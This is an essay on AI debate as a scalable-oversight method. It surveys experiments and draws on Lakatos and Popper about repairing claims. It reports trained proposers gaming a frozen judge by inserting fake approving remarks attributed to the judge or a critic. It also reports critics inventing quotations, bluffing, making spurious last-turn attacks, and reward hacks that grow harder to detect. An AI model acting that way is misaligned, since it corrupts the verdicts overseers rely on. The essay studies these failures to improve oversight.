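A drawback of holding the claim fixed in debate is that one confirmed flaw can defeat a proposer whose conclusion is true. Lakatos's Teacher would replace the faulty step and carry on. The theory can handle revisions to the argument more easily than revisions to the claim. Prover–estimator debate needs only one stable argument for the claim, so a proposer that loses with a fragile argument could try another in a new debate.

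If a proposer could revise the claim itself, each new version would have to include its definitions and start a fresh debate for the theorems to apply to it. The error rate allowed in each debate would also have to be lower. If a debate wrongly passes 1% of false claims, and a proposer can submit 50 false versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. Keeping the total near 1% would require an error rate of about 0.02% for each version.

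The protocol would also have to discourage the proposer from revising its claim into a trivial one. In a standard debate, the question determines how much the answer must cover, but a proposer that can revise its claim can choose an easier question. Irving and colleagues faced a similar problem with debaters who say they don't know, and wanted the judge to reward that answer only if the debater could successfully argue that ignorance was justified. Similarly, a proposer that excluded some cases could be required to defend the exclusion, and the critic could object by naming an excluded case for which the original claim held. If the proposer restricted its claim to convex polyhedra, for example, the critic could offer a cube with one corner pushed in. None of the theorems covers a game with this rule.

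## What happens when debaters are trained and judged

Several early studies of debate used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles several thousand words long. Debates with one or two turns per side did not clearly make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used skilled human debaters who could read the full text and human judges who could not, and the judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found the same advantage with language models as debaters. According to Quanta Magazine, the weaker models that judged in that work were right 76% of the time when the debaters were highly persuasive, and 54% of the time without a debate. Another 2024 paper, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, extended the comparison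 to mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Judges still tended to be more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but they were not consistently more accurate than when they answered alone. Much of the early benefit therefore seems to have come from debaters passing on facts that the judge lacked.

An AI that has read a story is a poor stand-in for an AI that reasons better than its judge. Most of these experiments also only measured the judge's verdicts and did not use them as rewards to train the debaters.

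### Training a proposer with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers kept the judge frozen, so it could not learn to recognise new tricks.

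The debate worked as follows:

1. The proposer (Alice) reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic (Bob) is the same model with different instructions. It also reasons in private, then writes a critique.
3. In a longer version, the proposer replies to the critique.
4. The judge reads the visible text and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, independently. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
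5. Training updates the shared model on both roles.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with a baseline in which the judge read only the solution, and with training on an answer key, which gave an approximate upper limit. In the other versions, they used the key only to measure results.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
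| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

This share is quite uncertain because the gap is small. Debate would have closed 66% of the gap if the true figure for the answer key were 75.9%, and 23% if the true figure for debate were 73.7%. The answer-key result also comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

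More importantly, the baseline's accuracy fell as training continued after the peak, while accuracy with debate held up. A developer with an answer key could stop training the baseline at its best point, but a developer who needs an AI judge usually has no key and can't tell when that point has passed.

To follow the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth:

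MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 630 of those and 90 of the 300 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.61. If the proposer learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 690 correct answers and 240 wrong ones. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.93 although it solves no more problems, and the MCC falls to 0.33. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, reward likewise kept rising while the MCC steadily fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

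### How the proposer fooled a judge without a critic

The baseline proposer learned to fill its solutions with approving remarks that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile one at a time, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The proposer answered 2⁷, or 128, because each of the first seven letters might or might not be left. It assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. Its solution called the case an easy win and included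 the remark "Bob can't find flaws", although this version of the experiment had no Bob. The judge retraced the argument and accepted it.

A critic could have refuted the answer with one case. If only letter 1 is left, the secretary might type it before letter 9 arrives, an order the proposer never counted. In general, if k of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places, or the secretary may have typed it already. That makes k + 2 possibilities for each set of k letters, and 704 in total.

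Kenton and colleagues tried two other ways to protect the judge without a critic, and both did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions, and the proposer learned even faster to win on qualities other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then declined faster, even though small steps should help a weak judge. The format may have taken effort away from the mathematics.

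A further experiment suggests that these tricks spread so easily because a phrase that persuades the judge works on almost any question, while a mathematical technique works on few. With only a fifth of the training problems, the proposer that learned from an answer key did noticeably worse on new problems, but the proposer that learned from the judge lost less of its reward on them.

### What the critic learned

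Adding a critic did not solve the problem at first. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for going over. The three limits gave similar results. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training without such a restriction. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

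Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even though it was instructed to confirm correct solutions and to put the truth before winning. A critic instructed to attack ended up behaving the same way. The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and this incentive outweighed its instructions.

Many of the critic's objections were useful. One problem asked for the smallest product of two quantities that add up to 8. The proposer worked out that one quantity must be at least about 3.62 and assumed it could equal that value, which made the product about 15.86. The critic correctly objected that no positive numbers produce the limiting value, and the judge rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the answer would have looked plausible to anyone who checked only its size.

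The critic also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but seldom a majority. In a problem about geometric sequences, where each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio, the proposer correctly gave x = 64 and x = ¼. The critic claimed that the proposer had mishandled x = 1, but the proposer had checked that case, and the judge dismissed the objection. The critic overlooked a harder case, x = ¼, where the sequence is −2, 0, 0 and is geometric only if the definition allows a ratio of zero. Raising it would have given the judge a dispute over a definition, like the one about Lakatos's cylinder.

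The judge was told to decide only whether the final answer was correct. A local counterexample therefore did not settle a case, since a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. In the minimum-product problem, the judge agreed with the critic's point but still tried and failed to find the true minimum before ruling. Kenton and colleagues note that judging the final answer is much harder than finding one faulty step, and that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. The measure of success also depends only on the final answer, so a proposer that reaches the right answer by a bad argument counts as correct.

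### A weaker judge, and proposers told to mislead

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing, routinely inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, often in bold type or capitals. These bluffs easily swayed the judge, although a simple text search would have exposed the invented quotations.

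Allowing the proposer a rebuttal helped this judge. Its reliability held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order, and with a rebuttal it nearly matched the accuracy that the ordinary judge had produced with a critique alone. The ordinary judge gained nothing from a rebuttal. The rebuttals weren't especially good, since the proposer also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. They may have helped because the proposer could deny an invented quotation, or because the critic no longer had the last word.

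Kenton and colleagues also instructed some proposers to give convincing wrong answers. At first they complied, and one revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training with a critic led the proposer to stop following the instruction, apparently because it was easier to win by solving the problem, and its peak accuracy came close to that of an ordinary proposer. When the critic was similarly instructed to mislead the handicapped judge, it kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, yet the proposer's accuracy still improved about as much. This is a mild test, because a model that follows a dishonest instruction may be much easier to correct than one that has learned dishonesty in training.

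### Better proposals from a worse judge

Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau ran a similar experiment in 2026, and Kenton and colleagues discuss it alongside their own. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, and the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from MATH, an older collection of competition questions. In the shorter debate, the proposer spoke once, then the critic spoke once. In the longer debate, each side spoke twice, and the critic again spoke last.

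The proposer became more accurate in every version. With the weaker judge, debate produced a better proposer than training without a critic and a worse one than training on an answer key. But the critic learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate, which Wells and colleagues call a spurious critique. In the longer debate, the critic also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

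The proposer probably kept improving while its judge got worse because the training method compared several attempts at the same problem and favoured those that scored above average. A harsh judge can still provide useful rewards if it is harsher on wrong answers than on right ones.

| Hypothetical judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Advantage of being correct | Verdicts that are right, if 75% of answers are correct |
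|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before spurious critiques | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 82.5% |
| After spurious critiques | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 46.3% |

The second judge would still push the proposer towards correct answers, but someone who relied on its verdicts would do worse than chance. A developer who only wants a better proposer might accept this, as long as the advantage doesn't disappear as the critic improves, but the debate has failed for someone who wants to know whether to believe a particular answer.

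These results come from a single training run for each version, and Wells and colleagues worked more on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic. The researchers suggest having both sides make their final statements at the same time, so that neither has the last word, and heavily penalizing critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious. The penalty would work only if the judge accepts more true objections than false ones.

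### Whether the critic needs training

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that using a fixed critic worked no better than using none, and concluded that the critic must be trained alongside the proposer. In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety organisation, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a method that imitates training without doing it.

For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A judge scored every complete exchange. To imitate a more highly trained critic, they gave more weight to the critiques that lowered the proposer's score, and to imitate a more highly trained proposer, they gave more weight to the solutions that scored well despite those critiques. The weights come from best-of-n selection, which means drawing n candidates at random and keeping the one with the highest score.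 If there are N candidates and r is a candidate's rank, with N for the best, then

P(select the candidate with rank r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

Drawing at random from 50 solutions n = 10 times gives an 18% chance of selecting the best one, compared with 2% for a single draw. Increasing n has an effect similar to training longer. The method lets researchers strengthen one side of a debate while holding the other constant, but generating the text cost about $500 per question.

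On programming problems, strengthening the proposer against a judge with no critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an unoptimised critic reversed the loss of accuracy. A critic also reduced judge hacking on formal proofs in Lean. Strengthening the critic made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three kinds of task (programming problems, Lean proofs and visual logic puzzles).

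Replies from the proposer raised accuracy on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. Debate also did better on the programs and puzzles than giving the proposer an equal amount of extra text for its own reasoning, but it did worse on the Lean proofs.

The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the researchers say they cannot rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic. Their method also chooses among arguments for one question at a time, so it can't show a model discovering a trick on one question and reusing it on thousands of others, as Kenton and colleagues' proposer did when it impersonated the judge. A fixed critic may be enough to select good answers but still fail against a proposer that has had weeks to learn its weaknesses.

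The debaters were also given no private reasoning, to save money. The critic often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them one by one before finding the real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

### When a critic helps the judge

A critic can help only if it has knowledge that the judge lacks. Elasky and colleagues tested this on five pairs of models, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from example grids. Their critic could agree with the proposer. They scored verdicts on correct and incorrect answers separately and averaged the two scores, so a judge that accepted everything would do badly. The table shows how many points debate added over consultancy, and how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

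| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

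Debate helped the three pairs in which the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judges in those two pairs also did much less of their own checking once a critic had spoken, and mostly summarised what each side had said.

In the pairs that benefited, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. For programs, the critic could offer an input that made the program fail, which gave the judge something specific to check. A second consultant didn't produce the same benefit, so the gain on programs came from more than giving the judge extra text to read.

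With only five pairs, the pattern might have another explanation, since the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. In every pair, the critic and judge came from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots. For the first pair, the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Earlier the same year, Elasky and Nakasako had found debate worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this worse.

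A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may not be able to convince a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to say whether a solution was correct, rewarding it according to an answer key, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another critic only when it led the frozen judge to the correct verdict, and that critic improved slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic for the critic to learn from.

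### A test of prover–estimator debate

In most of these debates, the critic could raise any objection, and no rule narrowed the dispute to a point the judge could check. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this unstructured format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play prover–estimator debate, a more structured format in which the critic estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.

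These experiments used questions from QuALITY and began with one-billion-parameter Llama models, far smaller than those in the other experiments. A stronger model checked the final subclaims. Training penalised the critic by the squared difference between the probability it assigned and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). It rewarded the proposer for exposing the critic's errors and for reaching correct answers.

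Neither the proposer nor the critic learned much. The critic's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The proposer's average reward remained mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version helps explain why. The proposer's subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and the critic gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, although it could read the passage. If the subclaims don't support the claim, the critic learns little about the claim by finding out whether they are true.

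Guan and Hou say their results do not refute the theory, but they see a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from them. Their experiment can't distinguish that explanation from a simpler one, which is that the models were too weak to play the game. The theory assumes that an honest proposer can produce a stable argument, and these proposers could barely produce a coherent one. The debates were also shallow, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments.

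### People as judges

Most of these experiments used AI judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used human judges, but they began with no strong opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied people with firm beliefs about COVID-19 and the climate. Carro and colleagues built on that study by asking whether debate could correct mistaken beliefs about ten less familiar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. They collected 507 human judgements.

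Each person chose between two statements, read an argument and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Each debater also had to keep a consistent general position. Carro and colleagues expected that, without this rule, the debaters would exploit ambiguous wording and end up defending much the same view in different words.

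After a debate, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, in which people could also ask the AI questions, the share did not clearly change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the experiment was small. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. The group started well below 50%, so its score might have moved closer to 50% just from people guessing again. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by about 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

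Combining judges' votes helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped people and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other people brought no further improvement.

The results for AI judges varied by model. The table shows judges that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
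|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of these models already answered correctly without debate, so debate had fewer errors to correct than it did with people.

Carro and colleagues also instructed judge models to hold a false belief. Debate made some of these judges more accurate, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but it made GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 even less accurate. A model told to hold a belief may be playing a part, so its refusal to change its mind is weak evidence of how it would treat a belief of its own.

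Using several copies of one model did not help either. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, a judge who alone held the correct view gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, compared with only 17.7% for a judge who alone held the wrong view. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models did improve through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

### Why the results differ

A gap in knowledge between debaters and judges explains some of the strongest results. The QuALITY judges did not have the text, and Carro and colleagues' human judges knew little about the topics, so debaters could supply missing facts. A consultant could supply facts too, but it argued for the wrong answer half the time, and nobody challenged it.

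Gaps in reasoning ability are harder to measure. The judge's own success at solving problems is a poor guide to how much debate helps. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and still benefited greatly from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not. It mattered more that the critic knew better than the judge and that the judge checked the critic's claims.

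Easy tasks can hide any effect of debate. When Wells and colleagues used a judge as strong as the debaters, the judge was almost perfect at the start, and training with or without a critic gave similar results. They also limited each piece of the debaters' writing to 768 tokens (several hundred words), which Kenton and colleagues believe artificially weakened a model that could already solve most of the problems. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, which left room for both the proposer and the critic to improve.

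The experiments also measured different things. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals did not improve individual verdicts, while Kenton and colleagues found them useful for training a proposer with a weak judge. Both can be true because rebuttals that change few verdicts may still, over thousands of rounds, discourage a critic from inventing quotations.

Having the last word does not by itself explain why critics overwhelmed the judge in one training experiment and not in the other. The critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main debates, but it was limited to 150 words. A critic with several hundred words has more room for emphatic repetition, which fits their finding that critics dominated when there was no limit. But the two teams also used different models, problems and judges. Separating these causes would require training the same models with short and long critiques,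 and varying who speaks last.

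## When repeated criticism yields truth and when it yields only a defensible claim

A proposer that is allowed to revise its claim, unlike the debaters in the training experiments, can end an argument by changing the claim until the critic has no objections left. The resulting claim is defensible, meaning that it survives the objections its critic raises before its judge, whether or not it is true.

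An example with invented numbers shows how far a defensible claim can be from a true one. A proposer claims that each of 100 cases has a certain property, and gives a proof. The claim is false for 10 of them. The critic can find 6 of these but will never find the other 4, however long it searches. For now, assume that the judge rules correctly on every counterexample.

### Where the exchange can end

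If the proposer excludes each failing case as the critic finds it, the critic runs out of objections after six rounds. The claim then covers 94 cases but is still false in 4 of them. The table compares this reply with the others.

| Proposer's reply | Cases covered | False cases still covered | Can this critic refute the result? | Is the result true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
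| Exclude each case the critic finds | 94 | 4 | No | No |
| Redefine "case" so that those six don't count | 94, though the wording still says "all cases" | 4 | No | No |
| Retreat to 40 cases that look safe | 40 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Make the broken proof step a condition, if all ten failures share it | 90 | 0 | No | Yes |

A judge who knows only that the objections have stopped cannot tell the last four results apart. The six rounds reduced the share of covered cases in which the claim fails from 10% to 4.3%. That helps someone who applies the claim to a covered case picked at random, but it does very little for someone who needs the claim as a step in a longer proof, because a single false case may be enough to break that proof.

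### What one broken step can reveal

In the last row, lemma-incorporation removes four failures that nobody has seen. The proof makes this possible. Say that it uses five lemmas, L₁ to L₅, and correctly establishes that any case x that satisfies all five has the property P:

L₁(x) ∧ L₂(x) ∧ L₃(x) ∧ L₄(x) ∧ L₅(x) ⟹ P(x).

A case without the property must then violate at least one lemma. If the other four lemmas hold in all 100 cases, every failure violates L₃, including those in the critic's blind spot. One counterexample is enough for the proposer to identify L₃, and the condition "L₃ holds" excludes all ten failures.

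The result depends on the rest of the proof being sound. If the proof relies on a hidden lemma, as Cauchy's did, a case can satisfy all five stated lemmas and still lack the property. The critic must also be able to find a case where each faulty lemma fails. If two of the four unseen failures violate only L₅, and the other eight failures violate L₃, nobody has any reason to suspect L₅. The repaired claim then covers 92 cases and is false in 2 of them. Critics may often miss every case that would expose a faulty lemma, because failures with the same cause tend to look alike, and a critic that misses one will probably miss the others.

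The condition can also exclude too much. If L₃ fails in 30 further cases that have the property for some other reason, the repaired claim covers only 60 cases. It is true in all 60, but it leaves out a third of the 90 cases in which the original claim was right. And if the only way to find out whether L₃ holds is to look for the property itself, the condition provides no information.

A proposer might assert without evidence that the failures have a common cause. A judge can test this by making the proposer state the condition after the first counterexample, before the critic reveals the other five. An arbitrary condition that excluded the first counterexample and nine other cases at random would catch all five about once in 570,000 attempts. One that excluded 60 cases, as the retreat to safe cases does, would catch them about 7% of the time, so success with a narrow condition is much stronger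 evidence of a common cause. Once all six counterexamples are known, anyone can write a condition that fits them, so the fit is only weak evidence. Even a narrow condition that catches all five may not cover the four unseen failures.

### Whether a repair gained anything

Karl Popper, whose philosophy of science strongly influenced Lakatos, addressed a similar problem in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. People can try to save a theory from a bad result by adding an assumption for that purpose, changing a definition, or doubting the experimenter or the theorist's competence. Popper conceded that no one can tell from a theory's logical form whether its defenders will do this, so he proposed rules for them. They may add an assumption only if it makes the theory easier to refute, and when they change a definition, they must let others examine the theory again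 as if it were new.

The rule about definitions applies to the redefinition in the table. Under this rule, the claim counts as a new one about 94 cases, even though its wording is unchanged, and the critic may attack it from the beginning. But if the same critic re-examines the claim, it finds nothing, and the four errors remain.

The rule about assumptions takes more care to apply. The original claim rules out 100 possible failures, one for each case. The repaired claims rule out 94, 40 and 90. By this count, every repair weakens the claim, and excluding cases one at a time weakens it least.

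Lemma-incorporation can make up the loss if the proposer also explains why the original claim failed, for example by saying that the property is missing in exactly the cases where L₃ fails. This rules out the property in the ten excluded cases and its absence in the other 90, which makes 100 again. A critic could refute it by finding an excluded case that has the property. A proposer who excluded the six cases individually could also say that they lack the property, but everyone already knows that. The stronger statement may be false, as it would be for Euler's formula, because the picture frame without joints can't be flattened but its total is still 2.

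In *Science as Falsification* (1963), Popper wrote that scientists can always save a theory with an ad hoc rescue, a change made only to escape a refutation, but that doing so lowers the theory's scientific standing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he still recognised that scientists can keep a theory after failed predictions if no rival predicts better, but that any revision must aim at new predictions that could turn out false.

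It can be hard to tell which rescues are ad hoc. Popper's example was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's suggestion that objects shrink in the direction of their motion, which explained why an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's movement through space. Popper wrote that this suggestion had no testable consequences, but later accepted Adolf Grünbaum's correction that it did. Similarly, if the Earth moves round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift during the year, but for nearly three centuries nobody could detect any shift. Copernicus's defenders replied that the stars were too far away, which looked like an excuse until better telescopes detected the shift in 1838.

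Lakatos later judged whole sequences of repairs, which he called research programmes. The theories in a programme share central ideas, while scientists revise the assumptions around them. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of progress, Halley's comet, which returned when and where Halley had calculated from Newton's theory. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose supporters, he said, explained each failed prediction after the event.

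In the constructed example, excluding cases one at a time produces a degenerating sequence. Each version only accommodates a counterexample already found, and none helps predict the next one. A proposer who identifies L₃ after one counterexample predicts nine further failures, and the critic's next five counterexamples are all among them.

Much of the reasoning that needs oversight makes no predictions of this kind. Lakatos had a version of the test for such reasoning, which he applied to the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap wanted to show how evidence can partly confirm a scientific theory. Each attempt created smaller problems, whose solutions created more, and in Lakatos's view Carnap ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Work degenerates in this sense when people solve only problems that their own earlier solutions created. An overseer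 could look for the same pattern in a long exchange by asking whether the latest repair still helps to answer the original question.

Degeneration does not prove that a claim is false, however. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged that the environmental programme, which tried to explain differences in IQ scores between groups by their environments, was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain these differences, and the environmental programme became stronger than the hereditarian one.

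A progressive record doesn't prove truth either. Lakatos pointed out that Popper had given no reason to think that following the rules of science leads to truth, its aim. A theory can make risky predictions, solve problems and pass every test so far, and still be false. Lakatos urged Popper to add a "whiff of 'inductivism'", an assumption that theories with good records are more likely to be true or close to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Lakatos's own account needs the same assumption. Whether this assumption is reasonable for AI dialogues depends on who makes the objections, who rules on them and what the proposer gains from each reply.

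### Objections that someone can check independently

The calculations so far assumed a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly upholds 30% of the objections to sound cases, a critic that objects to everything will remove 27 of the 90 cases that have the property. The claim then covers 67 cases instead of 94 and is still false in 4, so more criticism has narrowed the claim and raised its share of false cases from 4.3% to 6.0%.

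Repetition makes this worse. If the critic may object to each sound case five times, and the judge's mistakes are independent, only about 15 sound cases survive, along with the same 4 false ones. A judge who can settle an objection by calculation or by running a program gives the same answer each time, so the critic gains nothing by repeating it. For objections that rest on judgement, the rules would have to stop the critic from raising a rejected point again without new evidence.

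The judge may also reject true objections. If it recognises only three of the six counterexamples that the critic can find, excluding those three leaves 97 cases, 7 of them false.

### A cost for shrinking or redefining the claim

If a developer gives a proposer the same reward for any claim that survives criticism, the proposer has no incentive to make a claim that covers 90 true cases rather than 40. An obvious remedy is to award one point for each case the final claim covers, provided the critic can't refute the claim.

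| Reply | Points for coverage | After losing one point per exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude each case found | 94 | 88 |
| Make L₃ a condition | 90 | 89 |
| Retreat to 40 cases | 40 | 39 |

Rewarding coverage discourages the retreat, but it also favours the false claim over the true one, because the four undetected errors earn points like any other cases. Deducting one point for each separate exclusion puts the true claim ahead. The proposer could avoid most of this deduction by calling the six cases "irregular" and excluding irregular cases in a single clause, so the deduction would have to apply to definitions as well. That would also penalise harmless clarifications, such as the one that rules out the trivial group. A small penalty is tolerable if it leads proposers to state their conditions at the start.

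Checking some cases directly is a stronger correction. Suppose a developer can establish the truth about any single case with some effort, and checks ten of the cases a claim covers, chosen at random. On average, this finds 0.43 failures in the 94-case claim and none in the 90-case claim. A penalty of more than 9.4 points for each failure found then makes the true claim the better choice.

Checking a sample of cases works better for training than for deciding whether to believe a particular claim. Over thousands of claims, an average of 0.43 failures per ten checks gives the proposer a clear incentive to avoid errors. For a single claim, ten checks have only a 37% chance of finding any of the four errors, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 50 checks, more than half of the cases.

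### Critics who miss different things

If one critic finds 6 of 10 failures, the value of a second critic that also finds 6 depends on whether it misses the same ones. If the two critics' misses are independent, together they leave an average of 1.6 failures unfound, and five such critics have about a 90% chance of finding all ten. If the second critic misses the same four failures as the first, adding more critics of the same kind won't find them.

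The overlap between two critics' lists of failures can help estimate how many both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If each critic finds six failures and four appear on both lists, the estimate is 6 × 6 / 4 = 9 failures. The critics have found eight different ones, so about one should remain. But if both lists contain the same six, the estimate is six, even if four more exist. Perfect agreement may mean that the critics have found everything or that they search in the same way.

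The critic's blind spot also needs to differ from the proposer's. A careful proposer looks for counterexamples before it submits a claim. If it can find the same six as the critic, it will submit the 94-case version from the start, and the critic will have no objection. The record then contains a claim that needed no repairs, which looks better than one patched six times but has the same four errors. Kenton and colleagues used one model in both roles, which makes shared blind spots likely.

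Training can make the problem worse. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning, its AI agents discovered more complex reward hacks that were harder to detect. A critic that catches 60% of a proposer's errors at the start may catch a much smaller share later, because training discourages the errors it catches.

### Outcomes that argument does not control

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared oversight with the history of science in *evhub's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread he opened in 2022. Scientists keep reaching truths that nobody knew beforehand, so he asked what makes this possible and whether AI training could copy it.

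Hubinger first considered outcomes, such as whether an idea solves a real problem or predicts the result of an experiment. Judging ideas this way rewards people for making progress but not for sharing it, and it can't explain progress in philosophy, which may never involve an experiment. Another mechanism is peer review, in which researchers earn status from other researchers' judgements. Hubinger put debate in the same category because debaters also try to win a judge's approval. He thought this kind of judgement worked in mathematics, where results are easy to check, though even there people can exaggerate how interesting a result is. He was sceptical that it worked elsewhere and pointed to the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the work. He blamed the crisis on the pressure to produce papers that reviewers would like.

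Hubinger thought most good science came from people who cared about a problem, worked on it for a long time in good faith and shared what they found. The equivalent in training would be to let a model use a lot of computation on a problem and then teach it the result. He was also enthusiastic about markets, where people can profit from a good idea before anyone has proved it works, if they can persuade investors that it will. A developer could train models to forecast outcomes, then reward a model for ideas that would change those forecasts.

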